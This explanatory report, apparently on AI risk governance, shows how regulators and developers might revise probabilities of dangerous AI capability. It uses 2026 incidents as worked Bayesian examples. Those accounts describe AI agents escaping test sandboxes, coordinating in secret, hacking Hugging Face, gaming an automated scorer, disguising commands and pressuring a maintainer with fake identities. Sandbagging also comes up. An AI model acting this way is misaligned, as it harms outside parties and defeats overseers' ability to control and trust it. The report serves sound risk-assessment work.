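# Updating explicit probabilities of dangerous AI capability in governance decisions

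## What does it mean to update a probability of dangerous AI capability?

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments that oversee them, have to judge whether a model could do serious damage, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen or by breaking into computer networks. No single measurement is enough to decide this, so they have to rely on partial evidence and revise their judgement as more comes in. One way to do this is *formal updating*, in which an assessor states a probability and revises it by an explicit rule. The rule is normally Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The usual alternative is *holistic judgement*, in which the assessor weighs all the evidence together and reaches a conclusion, often in words, without a stated calculation.

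At the start of July 2026, an official at a regulator might have thought it unlikely that any current model could break into a company's systems without a person steering it. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach and stated that an autonomous AI agent had conducted the entire attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed five days later that the attackers were agents built on two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, which had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. The official clearly has to revise her view, but it is harder to say which part of it should change.

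### Four propositions

The breach bears on at least four propositions, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- *Ability*: the model can do the dangerous thing.
- *Tendency*: the model does it when nobody has asked for it.
- *Safeguards*: the measures around the model will hold.
- *Harm*: serious harm will follow.

The breach is close to proof of ability, but only for the two models working together with the tools they had. It does not show whether either could have done it alone. It is much weaker evidence of tendency, because the official does not know in how many comparable runs the agents stayed within their limits. The safeguards that failed were those around an internal test, which differ from the filters and monitoring on a public product. A breach of one company also falls short of a catastrophe.

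Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make similar distinctions when discussing loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Such a scenario requires sufficient capability, a propensity (tendency) to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The relevant features of the environment are the importance of the connected systems, the resources the AI system can reach and the actions it has permission to take. The same model can therefore pose quite different risks in a sealed test and in a bank's payment system.

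Ability and tendency also affect measured performance differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models this difference statistically. In its model, more ability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but too much or too little of a tendency does. In one example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average, but a very risk-averse system takes the $10 and a very risk-seeking one tries for the $500. Across six families of language models, ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The researchers deliberately induced the tendencies, which were mild ones such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The result supports distinguishing ability from tendency, but it does not show that anyone can yet measure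 a tendency to hack.

Measurement of models' tendencies seems to lag behind measurement of their capabilities. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares one model's dangerous capabilities with those of human experts and rival models on several tests, but its separate chapter on tendencies has only one assessment, of honesty.

Arguments for safety divide along the same lines. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, while a control argument relies on the safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves well although it could do great harm, and a deference argument relies on the assurances of credible AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments first and would need other arguments once models crossed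 *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards apply.

That shift matters to anyone who keeps a running probability. The probability of serious harm by this route is the product of four probabilities, each given the ones before it: that the model has the ability, that it uses the ability unprompted, that the safeguards fail, and that serious harm follows. If the first rises from 20% to 95% and the others stay the same, the product grows nearly fivefold. After that, further evidence of ability can raise the product by only about a twentieth, so the other three factors are more useful for an official to track than capability tests.

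The other factors may also change, since a more capable model may be better at getting past safeguards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies. They also treat capability scores only as inputs to a risk estimate, because the scores leave out the attacker's behaviour, the target and the path to harm. When a person deliberately directs the model to attack, that person's intentions replace the model's tendency as a factor in the product.

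A developer can judge that one risk factor has increased but the overall risk has hardly changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that one model showed a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". It still judged that this propensity did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions. That judgment may well be right, but an outsider cannot check it without figures for the other factors.

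### Who decides, and on what evidence

Regulators, government testing institutes and safety boards inside companies all make these judgements, but their powers differ greatly. A regulator can demand information and impose penalties. Australia plans a new regulator that will check safeguards, assess serious risks and run its own evaluations of models, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech news report that draws on Reuters. An institute such as the UK AI Security Institute tests models and advises, but does not license them. A company board can release, restrict or withdraw a model, and outsiders mostly have to trust its reasoning because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, there is no established way to validate the risks that a developer accepts before release. Companies also have their own escalation rules, such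 as the thresholds for passing a case upwards in OpenAI's incident plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

These bodies receive several kinds of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes a hazard (a flaw in the system), a situation (the flaw exposed to the outside world), a near miss (an event that could have caused harm) and a harm event (one that did). It counts only near misses and harm events as incidents. For example, a hole in a test environment would be a hazard, and an agent running there with a live internet connection would be a situation. If the agent got out and an engineer stopped it in time, that would be a near miss. If it broke into another firm's servers and did damage, that would be a harm event.

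Test results usually arrive before release, and success is stronger evidence of an ability than failure is of its absence. A model that completes a dangerous task in a sound test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn against concluding that the risk is low because a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, found none.

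Controlled trials give more direct evidence about harm. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, set both the same task and compare the results. The difference is the *uplift*, the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause harm from using the AI system.

The official also has to consider why a report was made, and what a month without reports indicates. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to disclose after such breakouts. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) holds that EU law covered this breach but may not cover future ones.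 Incidents can also take months to become public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI has said that it learned of this in August, and the Australian government made it public in September.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. With reporting this complete, a month with few reports is good evidence that few collisions happened, but it would be very weak evidence if disclosure were largely optional.

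### Belief as a number

A model either can or cannot break into an ordinary company network unaided, but an official may not know which. The probability she assigns is a *degree of belief*. If she assigns 20%, she thinks the model is about as likely to have this capability as she is to draw the only red ball from a bag of five. Touzet and colleagues recommend this reading for AI because the events of interest are rare and knowledge of them keeps changing, so there is no long run of cases from which to calculate a frequency.

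The *prior* is her probability before a piece of evidence, say 20% on the morning before the first report. The *posterior* is her probability after it, say 50% that evening, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

The *likelihood ratio*, which links the two, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. As an invented example, suppose a first report leaves open whether a person was steering the agent. She thinks such a report would turn up in 40% of cases where models have the ability and 10% of cases where they lack it. The ratio is four, so by Bayes' theorem her probability rises from 20% to 50%. A report that was equally likely either way has a ratio of one and should not change her probability, however alarming it sounds.

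*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated official gives each of a hundred events a 10% probability, about ten of them happen. Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate a frequency for a new case. To estimate how often a network intrusion ends in serious harm, for example, she might use all corporate network intrusions of the past five years. Intrusions by AI agents alone would be a closer match but a far smaller sample. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes taking the prior from the base rate in the relevant field, which differs between medical imaging and algorithmic trading, and refining it as incident data build up. That is sensible where a field has a base rate,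 but for an ability that no model had before this year, the estimate depends largely on which reference class she chooses.

### Three choices in one proposal

The proposal that regulators should update explicit probabilities has three parts: stating probabilities as numbers instead of words, revising those numbers by a rule instead of making a new estimate each time, and tying action to the numbers. A regulator can accept some parts and reject others.

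At present, AI risk estimates are usually expressed in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower grade, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader cannot tell from this whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or risen by a tenth. Numbers would make the size of the change clear, but Touzet and colleagues warn of a tendency to give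 figures disproportionate weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. One intermediate option is to place threats on a grid of likelihood and impact categories, as the UK's National Risk Register does.

Revising a probability by a rule is a further step. An official who judges afresh can consider anything, including factors that nobody thought to list, but she may also count the same incident twice without noticing or give a vivid case more weight than it deserves. To apply a rule, she must write down a prior and a likelihood ratio, and colleagues can dispute either. She still has to estimate both herself, and applying the rule won't reveal whether she estimated the ratio carelessly.

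Acting on a probability requires a *decision threshold*, the probability above which an action's expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If suspending access to a model is worth the disruption whenever the chance of a dangerous capability exceeds 30%, the threshold for suspension is 30%. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers model their risks and regulators compare the results with tolerance levels set in advance.

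Bayes' theorem and a probability threshold both need a number to work on, so a regulator who refuses numbers has refused all three choices in their strict form. That still leaves several combinations. Here is how the same official might respond to the same report under each, again with invented figures:

| Approach | What the official does | Number | Rule | Tied action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal assessment | Writes that the risk is "low, though higher than before" | No | No | No |
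| Number judged afresh | Rereads the evidence and moves from 20% to 40% | Yes | No | No |
| Number revised by rule | Records a likelihood ratio of four and moves from 20% to 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judged number with a threshold | Rereads the evidence, arrives at 40% and must suspend access, because policy sets the limit at 30% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automatic trigger | Records a ratio of four; the resulting 50% exceeds the limit and access stops with no further decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

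An action can also depend on something other than a probability. Several developers have adopted what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability. A company may therefore describe its risks entirely in words and still use a test result to trigger action.

An automatic trigger shifts discretion from the official handling an incident to whoever chose the prior and the threshold beforehand. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether one is more worried about acting too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Whoever sets a threshold makes that trade-off in advance, whereas an official relying on verbal assessments must make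 it again with each report, under whatever pressure exists at the time.

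## How do developers and regulators revise their risk judgements today?

Developers mostly judge the evidence from scratch and report the result in words. The numbers in their documents and in the law are usually test scores, sizes of harm or reporting deadlines, and rarely probabilities of harm. Anthropic's change of rating in August 2026 is a useful first case because the company publishes so much of its reasoning.

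### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe how models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place, and then assess the remaining risk. Staff experts write the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

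One risk is misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic has rated this risk four times in under a year. Bowman and colleagues covered the models in use in summer 2025, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic's April update covered Claude Mythos Preview, and the August report also covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

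| Date | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

In April Anthropic believed that the risk had risen, but it left the grade unchanged and reported the increase in a qualifying phrase. Anyone who followed only the grade would have dated the increase to August.

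Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a companion document on Claude Opus 4.6, gives the argument behind February's rating. Anthropic first claims that any model trained by its current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. It then reports that its tests of Opus 4.6, including simulated scenarios and inspection of the model's internal workings, found no evidence of such goals. Finally, it argues that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

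This is close to Bayesian reasoning, though Anthropic puts no number on any of its three parts. The opening claim works as a prior, and the clean test results are the evidence. The claim about hiding determines the likelihood ratio, because a clean result is weak evidence if a model with dangerous goals could also have produced it.

It did try to quantify one supporting point, that its training tasks do not encourage models to seek power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 on how much it encourages power-seeking, and none of the environments the model managed to grade scored above 18. But nobody knows how often an environment scoring 18 produces a power-seeking model, so the score can't be turned into a probability.

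The August report is more formal. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, and splits the main part of it into three kinds of misalignment. The risk from each kind is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented

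Anthropic then argues in words that the products are small:

| Kind of misalignment | Why little harm is expected | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in certain situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

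The formula improves on a bare verdict because a critic can say which term is wrong, as thezvi does for the second row. If misalignment is widespread and still unknown, the company's checks have missed it, and those checks are unlikely to stop the harm. The two terms depend on each other, so an assessor can't estimate them separately and multiply the results. Several claims also assume that current models are poor at evading oversight, and thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail if this assumption were wrong.

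The formula can't give a result without figures. As an invented example, suppose that "somewhat likely" to be stopped means that half the harm gets through. The second row then contributes 0.5% of the harm at stake if "very unlikely" means 1%, and 5% if it means 10%.

### What the words mean

The grades do not seem to have a scale behind them. The policy requires an analysis of the remaining risk but attaches no probability or range to "low" or "very low". Because thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates the two, he finds the conclusion "kind of vibey". In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", although the ratings are verbal.

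Anthropic also doesn't use the words consistently. Its February report rated three of its four priority risks "very low", in one case without qualification, and the fourth "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report's summary, however, calls all four risks "low". Using "low" to include "very low" is fine in ordinary English but unhelpful if the August change was a move from one defined grade to the next.

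The lack of a scale also affects the most puzzling part of the August decision. Anthropic held that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Yet the report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a planted backdoor, as "low". As thezvi points out, a total can't be lower than one of its parts, so this rating alone means the overall risk must be at least "low". Anthropic's position is inconsistent only if "low" is a grade rather than a loose description. thezvi would lean towards "medium", but without a scale it is hard to say how much of that disagreement is about the models and how much is about vocabulary.

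The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic cited are most likely those in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models, being tested without cyber safeguards, reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

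The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". I would not separate the two so sharply, because the uncertainty came from the disclosures, which were new evidence.

 

The incidents are also evidence about how well Anthropic notices misbehaviour, which its case relies on. By thezvi's account, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the affected evaluation before a retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI, found the three break-ins. If the review found them all, the rate of break-ins was low, at about one in 47,000. The delay in noticing them is harder to reconcile with a claim that safeguards would probably catch a serious attempt.

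### A correction to an earlier rating

The August report also retrospectively raised Anthropic's rating of the risk that its models posed in February, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report did not cover the platforms.

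Anthropic looked for signs that someone had exploited the gap. It had a model scan every message people had sent, which produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from its own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Although the evidence about harm was reassuring, the evidence about safeguards was bad, and Anthropic raised the rating. It added that it now thought other similar problems were more likely. That seems right, because a gap that lasts eleven months is evidence of how well a company finds its gaps. The same reasoning would apply to the misalignment rating, which also depends on Anthropic noticing when something goes wrong.

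### Who checked the rating, and what it changed

The decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This is public only because Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review the draft, and published its review. The model also judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published without addressing them in more detail. A review of Claude models by a Claude model is not independent, as the model acknowledged.

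Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It did not request one in August. An earlier review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests what one might have added. METR examined the February report's section on automated research, which rated the risk "very low", and concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later. A verbal rating can therefore be about right even when the published argument for it is weak, and readers can't detect that weakness from the rating alone.

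The policy requires no action when the rating moves from "very low" to "low". Anthropic would have to publish more analysis if risk across the industry were found to be "high" and it justified going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors. Below that level, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh risks against benefits case by case. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did halt external cyber evaluations and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August, but those measures responded to the incidents and did not require a change of rating.

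### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each type of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

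On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release for that reason. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level in cybersecurity.

"Cannot rule out" refers to a standard of proof. Someone might be unable to rule out that a model is Critical whether they think the chance is 3% or 60%. Readers therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether OpenAI's view shifted a lot in the 25 days before the designation or only slightly, but enough to cross the threshold.

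However, the phrase did have a practical effect. OpenAI acted while the question was still open, so the burden was on showing that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic reflected its greater uncertainty by changing a word in its report, and its policy left executives to decide the consequences. OpenAI's arrangement is easier for a regulator to monitor, although it still depends on the company's own view of what it can rule out.

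### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from such models. They can meet this requirement with a word such as "moderate", a grid entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", a percentage range and a sum of money, or a mixture of numbers and categories.

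Signatories must also say in advance which risks they would accept. They define risk tiers in measurable terms, normally levels of model capability, and leave a safety margin. They must update their assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that an incident or other development has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. It is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

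California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act does not set a minimum probability for such an event or require developers to estimate its probability. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

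Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents the Act covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This helps explain why a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, could fall below the reporting threshold. A regulator that relied on these reports alone would not learn of many near misses that ought to change its estimates.

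So neither text requires or forbids developers to state a numerical probability. Their definitions also differ from the companies' own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for threats such as fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and handles statutory definitions in separate documents. A "low" rating in its Risk Report is therefore not an estimate of catastrophic risk as California law defines it.

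### If-then thresholds and their critics

Most developers' frameworks avoid estimating risk by using if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree, before a particular release is at stake, that a model which helps a science graduate to make a biological weapon needs strong protection. A company also has a reason to build the safeguards early if it expects to reach a threshold. Anthropic counts this sort of pressure among the past successes of its policy.

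The main criticism of thresholds is that they measure ability, not risk. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress. thezvi reports on a related test in which models try to diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its researchers would reach 85%. These scores are useful measures of ability, but they don't show how much more probable a disaster is at 62.8% than at 50.3%, and under a simple threshold rule the increase has no consequence.

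*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assessed twelve developers' frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the level of risk a company is prepared to accept. The scores measure the companies' written frameworks, so they are not evidence that one company's models are more dangerous than another's. They do mean that even where a risk estimate exists, outsiders usually have no stated limit to compare it with.

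Thresholds also become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing risk reports for its strongest models whether or not they had crossed the threshold. By August its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, and Axios quotes the company as being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments. When tests can no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones, applying an if-then rule requires the same kind of overall judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

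A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, explaining that this would track the threat more closely. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic thought its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may well describe the danger better, but it is awkward that a model that might have met the old threshold does not meet the new one.

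thezvi now expects developers to revise or work around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous without crossing one. On this view the companies' judgement has been fairly good so far, but their commitments do not constrain it much. thezvi does not want thresholds that can never be relaxed, since nobody would then dare to set strict ones, and asks instead for a much higher bar for changing them while a decision is pending.

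Anthropic has also loosened its commitments about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Its earlier policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the change means outsiders can no longer infer from a crossed threshold what the company will do.

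The August report leaves a similar gap on backdoors that a model might plant in code to help its successors. Anthropic believes it could counter them and would invest the resources to do so "if required". thezvi asks Anthropic to specify when they would be required, and to turn the assurance into an if-then commitment.

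## How would an incident change the estimate, step by step?

The Hugging Face break-in is a good worked example because people who agreed on most of the facts drew opposite conclusions from it. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents were attempting a very hard hacking test in July 2026, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, shared findings on an improvised message board and looked for ways to cheat. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

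In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, the economist Tyler Cowen lists three possible updates. The attack came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which is a reason to worry more. But an inferior Chinese system seems to have defended Hugging Face well, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody was harmed. Both are reasons to worry less. Cowen concludes that the net effect is indeterminate and complains that few people pay attention to the two reassuring points.

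To work out the net effect of several updates, an assessor has to choose a proposition and estimate how much each update changes its probability. Knowing only whether each update raises or lowers the probability is not enough.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds of a proposition are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is therefore odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. In this form Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

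posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose the official has just read Hugging Face's 16 July statement blaming an autonomous agent. She is tracking two propositions. One is that some existing model can break into an ordinary company's network without a person directing it. The other is that an AI agent will cause serious harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage, within a year. All her inputs are illustrative.

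Her prior that a model with the capability exists is 30%. If one does, she thinks there was a 40% chance that she would have seen a report like this by now. If none does, she puts the chance at 2%, since Hugging Face would have had to mistake a human attacker for an agent. Her prior for serious harm is 5%, and she thinks the report is twice as likely if that harm is coming as if it is not.

| Step | Capability | Serious harm within a year |
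|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 5% |
| Prior odds | 0.43 | 0.053 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 / 0.02 = 20 | 2 |
| Posterior odds | 8.6 | 0.105 |
| Posterior | about 90% | about 9.5% |

The same report changes one probability by 60 percentage points and the other by less than five. If one commentator calls the incident decisive and another calls it minor, they may be judging different propositions.

She can check the ratio of two for harm against her other figures. Suppose she thinks serious harm within a year is 10% likely if a model already has the capability, and 3% likely if none does, because one may acquire it during the year. When the probability of the capability is 30%, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 3%, or 5.1%. When it is 90%, the probability of harm is 9.3%. This is close to the result in the table, so the two updates are consistent. To justify a ratio of ten for harm,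 she would have needed a further reason, such as evidence that agents attack without being told to.

### Which input drives the answer

The official can find out which of her guesses matter by changing them one at a time.

| Input changed | Low value → posterior | High value → posterior |
|---|---|---|
| *Capability (90% in the example)* | | |
| Prior | 10% → 69% | 50% → 95% |
| Chance of the report if a model has the ability | 0.2 → 81% | 0.8 → 94% |
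| Chance of the report if no model has it | 0.005 → 97% | 0.1 → 63% |
| *Serious harm (9.5% in the example)* | | |
| Prior | 1% → 2% | 20% → 33% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 → 2.6% | 5 → 21% |

For the capability estimate, the most worrying input is the chance of a false report. Her figure for the chance of a true report can be too low by at most a factor of 2.5, because a probability can't exceed one. But the chance of a false report could easily be 0.1 or 0.005 instead of 0.02, and few people can tell those apart by intuition. The most useful thing she can do is therefore to ask how Hugging Face knows that no person was steering the agents. OpenAI answered that question five days later when it admitted that the agents were its own. If she thought this admission was 20 times more likely with a real capability than without one, even after allowing for the first report, her probability would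 rise from 90% to over 99%.

For serious harm, the prior matters most. When probabilities are low, the posterior is roughly the prior times the likelihood ratio, so an incident does little to settle an existing disagreement. Two officials who start at 1% and 20% and agree on a likelihood ratio of 2 end at 2% and 33%.

The prior also explains why some well-informed people hardly reacted. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, finds it hard to understand anyone who updated on the incident, since anyone familiar with the literature on AI risk should have expected something like it. By the same arithmetic, an official who already put the probability of the capability at 95% would move only to 99.7%.

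Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, had a different experience. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she explains that she had assumed a few agents broke out separately, or that the test was designed for several agents. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had also assumed that the agents were after the answers to their tasks, but most could already derive the answers and attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised one command as another.

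Cotra now thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Alexander already expected that agents would at some point attack outsiders unprompted, while Cotra is discussing how far they would cooperate and hide what they did, so the two views do not really conflict. Most of the details that changed Cotra's view became public in August, so an official should give them a separate likelihood ratio and leave the July calculation unchanged.

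### Putting sizes on Cowen's updates

Alexander disputes both of Cowen's reassuring updates. On the Chinese model, he points out that the agents had already achieved their goal when Hugging Face brought the model in, and that it only helped analyse what had happened. Cowen's point about defence is still mildly reassuring about detection, though not about prevention. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting the break-in, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm.

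Alexander compares Cowen's reasoning from the absence of harm to that of someone who hears that a hurricane is coming, feels light rain from its first cloud and decides that it won't be so bad. The comparison is right that a harmless first incident is weak evidence of safety. Such an incident is perhaps 90% likely if agents are very dangerous and 98% likely if they are not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.92, which barely changes the estimate.

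An official who sides with Alexander might assign Cowen's three updates ratios of 3, 0.9 and 0.92, which together multiply her odds of serious harm by about 2.5 and raise her estimate from 5% to nearly 12%. Another official, who finds the incident less surprising and the defence more impressive, might choose 1.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply his odds by 0.84 and lower his estimate from 5% to 4.2%. Comparing the ratios shows that most of their disagreement is about how surprising the attack was. The arithmetic can't settle who is right, but they can now argue about that question directly.

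### A rate with a denominator

Nobody can tell from one break-in how many similar runs passed without trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a denominator two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, in an *Incident Report* covering 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

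The raw rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior over all possible rates. A common choice for someone who knows little is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which works as though she had already seen half a run with unsanctioned action and half a run without. She adds the real runs to these imaginary ones:

(0.5 + 10) / (1 + 122) = 8.5%

The 95% interval is about 4% to 14%. A stronger prior would matter more. If she had believed the rate was about 1%, with as much confidence as 100 earlier runs would justify, her estimate would be (1 + 10) / (100 + 122), or about 5%.

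The 8.5% doesn't describe any actual model, however. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5:

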